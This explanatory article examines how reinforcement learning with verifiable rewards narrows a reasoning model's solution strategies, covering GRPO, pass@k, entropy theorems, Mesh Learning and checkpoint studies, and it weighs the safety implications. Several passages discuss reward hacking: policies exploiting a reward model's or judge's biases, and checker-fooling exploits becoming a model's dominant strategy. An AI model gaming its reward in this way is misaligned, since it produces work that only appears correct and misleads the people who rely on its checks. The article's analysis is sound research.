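# Brittle convergence in reasoning-trained models and what it means for AI safety

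## How reasoning training narrows a model's solutions, and why safety researchers care

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe. RLVR is now a standard stage in building reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

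Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the share of problems that a model solves on the first attempt, but it often makes the model's outputs for a given prompt less varied. Researchers call this loss diversity collapse, sharpening or mode collapse, and this section uses "narrowing" for all three. Safety researchers care because the range of what a model might do affects both how it fails and how well anyone can check it beforehand.

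### How RLVR works

Training starts from a base model, which is a model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Developers often add supervised fine-tuning (SFT) next, which is training on worked examples, frequently written by another model. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped SFT for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so this model shows the procedure without it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the settings.

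Each training step began with 32 questions, and the policy answered each one 16 times. Because sampling is random, these complete attempts, or rollouts, differed from one another. A program then graded all 512 rollouts. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with the known result, and for programming, it ran the code against test cases. Rollouts earned one reward for a correct result and another of equal weight for following the requested format. DeepSeek-AI graded with fixed rules rather than a neural network because neural reward models had proved prone to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward through a flaw in the reward calculation instead of by doing the task.

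Next comes a comparison within each group of 16. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt. If rollout i has reward r_i, its score, known as its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and a correct rollout earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the comparison doesn't change the policy. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needed one extra network to predict which answers people prefer and another to estimate the expected reward. RLVR with GRPO needs neither, as Raschka explains in *The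 State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, so it takes much less compute to run.

The update then changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. GRPO limits the change by clipping the ratio between a rollout's new and old probability, and by applying a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model. Training then continues with the next 32 questions. Over 10,400 such steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

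The accuracy reward does not depend on how a rollout reached its answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out that a correct solution therefore gets the same reward whether it repeats a familiar one or is entirely new. When they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task, its correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations.

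### What pass@k measures

The usual yardstick for a model that may try a problem several times is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark score is the average of this quantity over the problems.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

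1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. This estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who also showed that the obvious shortcut, putting the observed success rate c/n into the first formula, gives a biased result. With 3 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, for instance, the shortcut gives 0.83 and the unbiased estimator 0.92.

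An invented example shows why the choice of k matters. Two models face the same two problems.

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Model B is the better choice when only one attempt is allowed. With eight attempts, model A is far ahead, because model B's extra attempts go to problems it has already solved or will never solve. Model A already leads at k = 2, where it scores 0.51 and B scores just under 0.50. Turning A into B would therefore look like progress on a leaderboard that reports pass@1, even though it would lower the pass@8 score.

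A high pass@8 is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best of k samples. Pass@1 measures how often a user who receives a single answer gets a correct one.

### Three things that "less diversity" can mean

In much of the RLVR literature, lost diversity means that the model solves fewer problems when it has many tries. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define diversity collapse as pass@1 improving while pass@k at high k gets worse. Model B in the table has this defect relative to model A, and some real systems have it too. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that a base model overtook the version trained with RLVR on AIME 2024 once each had 8,192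 attempts per problem.

A model can also keep solving every problem while using fewer strategies, meaning distinct methods of solution rather than different wordings. pass@k does not measure this change. If a problem has two valid methods, one model might solve it with each method in 45% of attempts, while another solves it with the first method in 90% and never uses the second. Both have a success rate of p = 0.9, so their pass@k is identical at every k. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the formula includes p but not how the correct attempts are divided among methods.

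They also demonstrate this in an experiment with one small model and grade-school math problems, comparing GRPO with a simpler method that fine-tunes the model on its own shortest correct answers. The GRPO models' correct solutions were about 15% less diverse, measured by the share of three-word sequences that did not repeat. Yet GRPO scored clearly higher on pass@1, and pass@8 and pass@32 showed no detectable difference between the methods. A team that looked only at these scores would have picked the GRPO model without knowing that its solutions were less varied.

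Counting word sequences can also mislead, because solutions with different wording may share a strategy. Two solutions may both use the discriminant of a quadratic but look different because one rearranges the algebra and the other writes out every step. Solutions that use different methods can also look alike, because they restate the same problem and share its notation. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people label pairs of correct solutions as using the same approach or different ones. Light rewording was enough to make pairs with the same approach score as less similar on standard text measures than pairs with different approaches. They therefore used a language model to sort solutions by approach, and its judgments matched the human labels 85% of the time.

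GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B cut the average number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions from 2.30 to 1.79. The model's pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, but on a different set of problems. A training method that rewarded varied text produced fewer distinct approaches than plain GRPO, averaging 1.52. About four fifths of the textual variety it gained late in training came from solutions that shared an approach. Using a judge model to reward varied approaches directly worked no better, because the policy learned to exploit biases in the judge's scoring.

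Some tasks need no judge because a program can tell the valid solutions apart. One is graph colouring, which means assigning colours to the points of a network so that no two linked points match. d'Aliberti and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, gave a valid colouring in all 1,024 attempts across 128 such problems, but eight attempts at a problem yielded only 1.16 different colourings on average. Its solution coverage, the share of all valid solutions that turn up in a fixed number of attempts, was therefore low despite its perfect accuracy. This result concerns variety in answers, not methods, and without a measurement before training we cannot tell how much of the concentration is due to RLVR.

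The remaining meaning is that different models may produce similar outputs. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), researchers collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. The 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight different models on average. Part of that similarity may come from how it was measured. According to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), between 20% and 32% of response pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas pass the original study's similarity threshold. The original pairs pass it two to three times as often, but the re-evaluation leaves open whether the effect is real.

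Models can each narrow their solutions and still differ from one another. In experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues, different models settled on different answers, and pooling the responses of two models covered more solutions than either covered alone. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-ended text, with similarity scores of 0.857 between responses from the same model and 0.750 between responses from different models. Researchers can therefore infer little about a thousand different models from evidence about a thousand copies of one model, or vice versa.

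### When narrowing is harmless

Teams that train models rarely count strategies. They watch entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy π and a prompt x it is

H = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x),

summed over all possible outputs y. Low entropy means that a few outputs hold most of the probability. Training software usually logs a cheaper relative, the average entropy of the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the two can part company. Wu and colleagues found cases in which token-level entropy rose during RLVR while the final answers became less varied.

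A fall in even the full entropy can be harmful or harmless. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) splits entropy exactly into uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed, variety among successful attempts, and variety among failed ones. For successful attempts with sound reasoning, the paper also separates variety of strategy from variety of wording. Entropy can fall through a drop in any of these parts. The fall is harmless if it happens because the policy stops making some kinds of mistake. Yu and colleagues call a shift of probability from failed to successful attempts "successful learning, not collapse". They reserve "harmful collapse" for a loss of correct strategies that coincides with lower pass@k at large k or with weaker performance on unfamiliar problems.

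Their own experiments show both kinds of loss. Across six RLVR algorithms and two model sizes, failed attempts generally had higher token entropy than successful ones, which fits the harmless interpretation. But every trained model also lost some variety in its correct solutions, keeping between 83.7% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number of correct strategies. These losses are mostly modest, and the experiments used one training run per setting on a single model family.

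Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, reject the view that this narrowing is harmless late in training. They define a strategy as a group of attempts that a training update strengthens or weakens together. On a mathematics benchmark, these groups largely matched recognisable solution methods. Across two model families and five training recipes, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly. Prompts meant to bring out distinct methods worked less and less well, and the researchers attribute the crash to the loss of those methods. A crash alone would not prove that explanation. In one run by Yu and colleagues, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses hit the length limit, so that almost none reached a final answer in the required form.

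"Brittle convergence" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. It refers to a suspected outcome in which training settles on a few ways of solving problems, which then fail when conditions change. The narrowing and the failure need separate evidence. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning that sharpened output distributions can bring "brittleness under distribution shift". But their concern is calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a model can be badly calibrated whether it uses many strategies or one.

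### Four safety questions

Narrowed models may or may not break more easily under distribution shift, when inputs or conditions in use differ from those in training. A model with one method left may have no alternative if a change makes that method fail. But training may equally have kept the most dependable method and discarded the fragile ones.

Narrowing could also affect reward hacking, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has tried it. A narrow policy tries fewer unusual behaviours, which could lower the expected number of rewarded rollouts per training step that use a given exploit. But if the exploit is among the few behaviours that remain, narrowing could make it the model's usual approach.

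One model may run in thousands of deployments at once. If all of them solve a task the same way, a single awkward input could cause correlated failures, meaning that copies fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Uniformity also has an advantage, because engineers who find a shared fault once could correct it everywhere.

Finally, narrow behaviour may be easier to predict and audit. An auditor who samples a narrow model a few dozen times may see nearly everything it commonly does, which would mean less testing and more dependable results. But if training has made a harmful behaviour rare without removing it, the auditor could miss it and wrongly conclude that the model is safe. The behaviour could still appear when the model answers millions of prompts.

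## What the mathematics predicts about concentration and robustness

All four questions start from the observation that reward training narrows a model's range of strategies, even though every correct solution earns the same reward. A calculation with three strategies shows why training favors the common ones.

### Why common strategies pull ahead

Suppose that a policy has a few strategies for one problem. Each strategy i has an adjustable score θ_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j). If strategy i earns reward r_i, the expected reward is R = Σ p_i r_i. Gradient ascent moves the scores in the direction that raises R fastest, which gives

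dθ_i/dt = p_i (r_i − R).

The factor p_i creates the bias. The policy uses a common strategy more often, so a change in that strategy's score has more effect on the expected reward. For two correct strategies that both earn reward 1, the logarithm of p_1/p_2 is simply θ_1 − θ_2, and it grows at the rate

(p_1 − p_2)(1 − R).

The more common strategy therefore pulls ahead as long as some attempts still fail. Two equally common strategies stay level.

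In the following example, methods A and B are always correct and method C is always wrong, so the expected reward starts at 0.8.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Initial rate of change of the score | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.16 |
| Initial rate of change of the probability | +0.0432 | −0.0016 | −0.0416 |
| Probability once accuracy reaches 99% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

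The log-ratio of A to B initially grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Method B's score rises, but A's rises so much faster that B loses probability from the start, even though B never gives a wrong answer. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, A's lead has grown from 3:1 to about 10:1. The lead then grows more and more slowly, because few failures remain to drive it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the speed but not the path.

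A language model's strategies, unlike those in this example, share parameters, so rewarding one method can also strengthen another, for instance when both rely on careful algebra.

### What sampling adds

The calculation assumes that training uses the exact reward of every strategy. In practice, training uses only the rewards of strategies that appear in a group of rollouts. A strategy with a 10% share has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of being absent from a group of eight and a 19% chance of being absent from a group of 16. For a strategy with a 1% share, the chance of being absent from a group of 16 is 85%.

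When a correct strategy is absent from a sampled group, its score does not change, while the scores of the correct strategies in the group rise. This does not affect the plain gradient averaged over many groups. But a training run follows only one sequence of groups, and a strategy that falls behind by chance is absent from later groups more often. Sampling can therefore cause two strategies that start with equal scores to end up with different ones.

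Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, proved related results for whole solutions in a simplified setting. A base model generates N solutions, and a checker assigns reward 1 to the correct ones among them. Every other solution gets 0, including correct solutions that the model did not happen to generate. The trained policy then maximises expected reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The best policy gives each solution a probability proportional to

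(base probability) × exp(reward/β).

The first result, selection bias, is that training raises the probability of a correct solution only if the solution appears in the sample. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − π)^N, where π is the solution's base probability and N is the sample size, so common solutions are more likely to benefit. The second result, reinforcement bias, applies when the checker has evaluated every correct solution. Each one then gains probability in proportion to what it already had.

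In this setting, the relative variety of correct solutions falls when the sample misses some of them. Reinforcement bias alone does not reduce it. For the same three methods, we can choose β so that a reward of 1 multiplies a method's weight by ten. If the sample includes both correct methods, A rises from 0.60 to 0.73 and B from 0.20 to 0.24. A gains three times as much, but the ratio of A to B remains 3 to 1. If the sample misses B, A rises to 0.94 and B falls to 0.03, a ratio of 30 to 1.

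Gai and colleagues propose a remedy that gives improbable solutions a bonus if they are correct and a penalty if they are incorrect. Ordinary GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than the base model with one attempt but 3.8 points lower with 8,192. The modified version scored higher than the base model in both cases, by 12.7 and 1.6 points. A bonus for entropy in all solutions, right or wrong, lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 distinct solutions, but raised it by 3.4% on an arithmetic game with an average of 15.7.

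### How far entropy has to fall

A rise in expected reward also limits how much entropy a policy can have. Suppose that a problem has K correct strategies and M wrong ones. The three-way split of entropy that Yu and colleagues used then gives the bound

H ≤ h(R) + R log K + (1 − R) log M,

where h(R) is the entropy of a single success-or-failure outcome with success probability R. Once R exceeds K/(K + M), the success rate of random guessing, this ceiling falls as R rises. With 4 correct strategies and 96 wrong ones, it falls from 6.6 bits at R = 0.04 to 5.3 bits at R = 0.5 and 2.9 bits at R = 0.9.

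At R = 1 the ceiling is still 2 bits, which is enough for the policy to use all four correct strategies equally often. A policy that starts near the ceiling must lose entropy as it improves, but it can keep every correct strategy. The bound explains why entropy falls in successful training, but gives no reason to expect the policy to narrow its range of correct solutions.

### A theory of late collapse

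Huang and colleagues went further and tried to explain the abrupt late losses of accuracy that they saw in both Qwen and Phi models. Their theory defines strategies by how training affects them. For each attempt i, let U_i be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. An update on attempt j changes the log-probability of attempt i by about

η A_j K_ij, with K_ij = U_i · U_j,

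where η is the learning rate and A_j is the advantage of attempt j. The number K_ij is the coupling between the attempts. In the three-method example, the coupling between A and B is −0.36, so rewarding A makes B less probable.

Two attempts are neighbours if their coupling is positive and, for every other examined attempt, their couplings with it are nearly equal. A strategy is a set of attempts with exactly the same neighbours. In a test on correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pairs that shared a recognisable method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that did not.

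Their concentration theorem covers GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO. It assumes training by gradient descent and a test accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1. It also requires the learning rate, the solution length L in tokens and the clipping limit ε_clip to satisfy

η ≪ ε_clip < 1 ≪ L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³.

Under these conditions, with high probability over the randomness of training, the model comes to put nearly all its probability for each problem on one strategy. This concentration develops in far fewer than L steps and lasts until step 1/η. The growth in a strategy's probability depends on its coupling with solutions to all the training problems, so widely useful methods tend to become more probable than specialised ones.

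A further theorem concerns the capacity that accuracy requires. Take N test problems with at least m initial strategies each, and a model with accuracy P. Let γ be the chance that a strategy for one problem produces the answer to another. The number of usable strategies across the whole test set must then be at least of order

m N^(P − γ).

Huang and colleagues argue that concentration eventually reduces the number of strategies below what accuracy requires, and that accuracy then crashes.

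They also prove that a fixed penalty for moving away from a reference model cannot always prevent concentration. The result covers KL divergence in both directions and Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric alternative with an upper limit. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the runner-up's by a large enough multiple of the penalty strength β, the best strategy ends up with nearly all the probability. With the usual KL penalty, a gap of 4.3β is enough to raise its share from 20% to 95%, and with JS a gap of 13.9β is always enough to reach 95%. When the best strategies earn equal rewards, the gap is zero and the theorem does not apply. Under the formula from Gai and colleagues, their ratio then stays at its reference value. How well such penalties work in practice has to be tested experimentally.

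### The warning index and Mesh Learning

Tracking strategies directly during training would be expensive, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper warning signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index. For G rollouts it is

‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²,

where v_i is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores. It equals 1 when these gradients are unrelated on average and G when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations from its typical value before RLVR. In GRPO training the index crossed this threshold early, well before accuracy collapsed.

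An early alarm is useful only if healthy runs rarely trigger it. A low reading does not prove that a run is safe, because the supporting theorem shows only that similar output gradients imply similar parameter gradients. A detector that never missed a collapse would need the converse.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, a separate language model suggests four methods for each problem, and each suggestion starts its own group of rollouts. During training, a penalty applies when one method's correct solutions gain probability faster than those from the other methods, measured against a fixed reference model.

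Mesh Learning had the highest accuracy in all eight combinations of two Qwen models and four benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, while the best competing methods scored 43.3%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 86.8% compared with 84.3%. Its pass@128 advantage was 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 points on AIME 2025. The single-attempt gain on AIME 2026 was only about four problems out of 30, but the consistent results across benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation.

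GRPO with the same method suggestions also scored 43.3% on AIME 2026, so the suggestions alone were not enough and the balancing penalty seems to matter. The penalty did not preserve every kind of variety. In one worked example, a model trained with Mesh Learning used one method in three of ten attempts and another in the other seven, but attempts with the same method were over 95% similar. The two methods were also similar, since one simplified powers before multiplying and the other multiplied first.

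### Do the assumptions hold?

Mesh Learning's success suggests that preserving strategies is useful, but it does not confirm the theorems, whose assumptions fit real training less well than the paper implies.

It is doubtful whether the learning rate from the experiments fits the theorem. Huang and colleagues trained with a rate of 10⁻⁶ and used that number in their conditions for gradient descent, but they did not name their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The usual choice is AdamW, which RLVR inherited almost unchanged from earlier stages of training, according to *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). AdamW rescales the step for each parameter by the size of its recent gradients. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that plain gradient descent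 could match AdamW's results in RLVR but needed a much larger learning rate. If the collapsing runs used AdamW, 10⁻⁶ is the wrong rate to use in a theorem about plain gradient descent.

The proofs also contain two incompatible estimates of how fast the policy moves. The concentration proof implies a change of order ηL² per step. With η = 10⁻⁶ and L = 1,024, that is about 1, so ignoring unknown constants, concentration would take roughly one step. The capacity proof uses a change of order η per step, which adds up to less than 1% over the period when concentration is supposed to occur. A policy that has barely moved cannot have put nearly all its probability on one strategy, whatever its accuracy. The contradiction that is meant to explain the crash may therefore come from these incompatible estimates.

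The concentration proof also requires different strategies to have different average advantages. With a right-or-wrong reward under GRPO, two strategies that always succeed have the same advantage, so the proof shows a shift away from failing strategies but not towards a single successful one. The softmax calculation does predict further concentration between the successful strategies because their shares are unequal, but this slows as failures disappear.

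The capacity theorem depends on how much answers vary across questions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover GPQA, a science test with four answer options per question. Many GPQA questions share the same answer, so γ is close to 1 and concentration need not cause a crash. The bound is also weak where answers vary, because it counts strategies over the whole test set. A model with one strategy for each of 500 problems has 500 strategies, but the proof requires at most about 320 at 81.6% accuracy, which is GRPO's score on MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B. A model could therefore keep only one method per problem and still satisfy the bound.

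### Do stable runs refute the theory?

A run that never crashes is weak evidence against the theory, since the concentration theorem is probabilistic and Huang and colleagues expect occasional exceptions. The theorems also do not give a step by which accuracy must fall, so a short run may have stopped before a crash. The concentration result extends to a million steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues ran their main experiments for 270 steps and DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400.

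Run length is a less convincing explanation for a lack of concentration, because concentration should occur in far fewer steps than a solution has tokens. Solutions in these experiments were limited to between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. Stable runs of that many steps would therefore be evidence against the theory if their strategies remained varied. So would runs in which one strategy took over but answers were diverse and accuracy stayed high.

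Yu and colleagues measured mostly modest losses of correct strategies, which fits gradual narrowing better than near-total concentration. This is not a direct test, because they counted strategies differently.

The crashes could also have other causes. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics example of a collapsed model, the model chose a suitable formula and applied it correctly, but failed because of an arithmetic error in the final simplification. A second method might have rescued it. They also describe some trajectories from standard RLVR as repetitive or never-ending, and these can lower accuracy just by hitting length limits.

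### Why a spread-out policy can be more robust

Even if concentration is real, it matters for robustness only if the surviving strategies fail when conditions change. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give a formal reason to value variety. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for success and adds a bonus, with strength α, for the entropy of its action choices. In one experiment, policies learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then added an obstacle. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

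Their first theorem concerns changes in the reward. An imaginary adversary watches the policy and replaces the reward r with a worse one, r′, within a budget ε. The allowed rewards, known as the robust set, are those for which

E_π [ Σ_t log Σ_a exp( r(s_t, a) − r′(s_t, a) ) ] ≤ ε,

where s_t is the situation at step t and a ranges over the possible actions. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the inner sum. The worst expected reward over this set equals the maximum-entropy objective, apart from a constant that depends on the budget.

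For example, two correct methods each earn reward 1, and the adversary's budget is log 2, the smallest that includes the original reward. A policy that uses both methods equally has a worst-case reward of 1.00. The worst case falls to 0.63 with a 90/10 split and to 0.31 with a single method. The adversary can do more damage to a policy that relies on one method because it can use its whole budget against that method.

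The other theorem concerns the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. The robust set contains alternative dynamics p′ for which

E [ Σ_t log Σ_a Σ_s′ p(s′ | s_t, a) / p′(s′ | s_t, a) ] ≤ ε.

The policy must train on a more pessimistic reward, (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next situation, where T is the number of steps. Its maximum-entropy score on that reward then gives a lower bound on its performance under the worst dynamics in the set. The budget ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so a policy with more entropy has a larger guaranteed budget.

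The experiments agreed with the theory over a limited range. In a peg-insertion task, the researchers searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Both kinds of policy worked with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy worked at 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither worked beyond that. In another test, only the largest entropy bonus protected against large disturbances.

### How far the guarantee carries over to language models

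The guarantee for dynamics is of little use for a model that writes a single answer. As Gai and colleagues note, the next situation is the text so far plus the chosen token, so the dynamics are not uncertain. Rewording the question changes the starting point, and the robust set does not cover changes of that kind.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, even unchanged dynamics use up log V of the budget per token, or about 11.5 for V = 100,000. The policy's guaranteed budget per token is only its entropy, which reaches that level only if it picks tokens uniformly at random. The theorem also requires positive rewards, whereas a wrong answer in RLVR often earns zero. The theorem fits agents that use tools better, because a tool can fail or respond unexpectedly, but the budget shortfall remains.

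The guarantee for rewards is easier to extend to RLVR, which often has no entropy bonus, because similar algebra applies to a KL penalty. A policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty also maximises its worst-case reward over a set of altered rewards, and the reference model determines how much each solution's reward can fall. This protects against some errors in the reward but not against unfamiliar problems.

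An entropy bonus may also lead a language model to vary only its wording, which provides no alternative if the underlying method fails. The reward for varied text that Lee and colleagues tested had this weakness.

Protecting against the worst case does not necessarily improve the average. Suppose a change in conditions disables one of two methods, with equal probability. A policy that uses both methods equally succeeds in half its attempts, whichever method fails. A policy that always uses the same method succeeds either every time or never, so its average is also one half. With eight independent attempts and a way to recognise success, the mixed policy succeeds 99.6% of the time, while the committed policy still succeeds half the time. If one method is less likely to fail and training has kept that one, the committed policy has the higher average success rate on a single attempt.

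### What theorems can show about safety

Theorems of this kind can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce narrowing and identify the quantities that control it. In the softmax result, for example, these are the initial shares of the strategies and the failures that remain. Theorems can also rule out general claims, such as that equal rewards guarantee lasting variety or that high accuracy requires a single method. But they cannot predict how much a particular model will narrow unless the constants are known, and they cannot show whether the surviving strategy is safe.

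In all these results, the reward is whatever the checker awards, so an exploit that fools the checker counts as a correct strategy. In the three-method example, training reduces the exploit's share from 20% to 9% if the exploit is method B, but raises it from 60% to 90% if it is method A. Even an exploit with a 5% share will gain on an honest method with a 95% share if the exploit always earns the reward and the honest method earns it half the time.

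## Checkpoint studies: which solutions are lost and which are only unused

If a strategy no longer appears in several hundred attempts, the model may have lost the ability to use it, or it may still be able to use the strategy but not do so. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

### Base models win when attempts are plentiful

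*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) began the dispute over what RLVR adds. Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given many. The base models could already produce the reasoning paths that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, and that this limit often tightens as training continues. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

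Wu and colleagues then counted the problems that models gained and lost. With thousands of attempts per problem, ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, solved 48 problems that its starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Losses exceeded gains in the larger models too, though by less. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, gained 16 problems and lost 23.

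These losses are real but small. Every model from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in the main comparison still solved at least 93% of the problems its starting model could solve. The best-known reversal, on AIME 2024, was 93.3% against 83.3%, or three problems out of 30. Some starting models, including ProRL's, had already gone through SFT, so these comparisons isolate the effect of RLVR but don't always start from a true base model.

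Researchers still disagree about the conclusion. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), one reply, states the opposite view in its title. Counting solved problems cannot settle the disagreement, because a model may miss a problem by never trying a workable method or by trying one and making a mistake.

### A task in which every solution is known

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown to separate these two failures. The player must reach a target using each of three or four given numbers exactly once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could measure solution coverage exactly. A second, independently written program produced the same lists for all 500 problems checked.

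They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps. Each checkpoint then made 320 attempts at each of 150 new problems. They also used 135 problems to evaluate a public series of checkpoints from a GRPO run.

| | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.051 | 0.285 | 0.121 | 0.429 |
| pass@64 | 0.500 | 0.376 | 0.633 | 0.570 |
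| pass@256 | 0.596 | 0.385 | 0.750 | 0.621 |
| Solution coverage | 0.337 | 0.111 | 0.467 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, single-attempt accuracy rose by a factor of 5.6, while coverage fell by two thirds. Zhou and Li describe the accuracy gain as "more than fiftyfold", which is inconsistent with their table.

The comparison starts at step 50 because the base model put fewer than 3% of its outputs in the required format. Its coverage was 0.097 and its pass@256 was 0.228, both lower than at the end of training. This run therefore did not reproduce the reversal that Yue and colleagues reported. Variety grew as the model learned the format and then shrank.

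The model solved 91 problems at step 50. At step 275 it still solved 64% of them, but it produced only 31% of the solutions it had found earlier. On the 58 problems it solved at both steps, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737 and pass@64 rose only slightly, from 0.960 to 0.971. Coverage on these problems fell from 0.564 to 0.286, a drop that does not show up in the pass@k scores.

### Starting a solution and carrying it out

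Zhou and Li grouped solutions into families by their first number and operator. Both solutions above belong to the family "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through family b is then a product:

P(solve through b) = P(start b) × P(finish, given that b has started).

To measure the second factor, they gave the model a written opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and had it finish the arithmetic. At step 275, the model completed a solution from a chosen family in 1.8% of attempts without the opening and 21.2% with it.

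Part of this rise is automatic, because supplying the opening sets the first factor to 1. The starting figure may also be unusually low, since without an opening the test prompt led to a valid solution of any kind in only 6.0% of attempts, compared with the model's normal 28.5%. Two other comparisons are more informative. Only 7.0% of the possible ways to continue from these openings reach the target, so the model did much better than random arithmetic. At step 50 it had finished the same families only 11.3% of the time, so training had made it better at finishing these solutions even though it had become less likely to start them.

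The GRPO run showed the same pattern more weakly. The opening raised completion from 10.4% to 18.8% at the last checkpoint. Completion with an opening was 13.1% at the first checkpoint.

A separate test measured how probable each PPO checkpoint made correct solutions written by the solver. Between steps 25 and 275, a typical token before the first operator became about 90 times less probable, while a typical later token became only 1.3 times less probable. The loss of variety is therefore concentrated in the opening, but later tokens still account for about a quarter of the total fall in log-probability because there are more of them.

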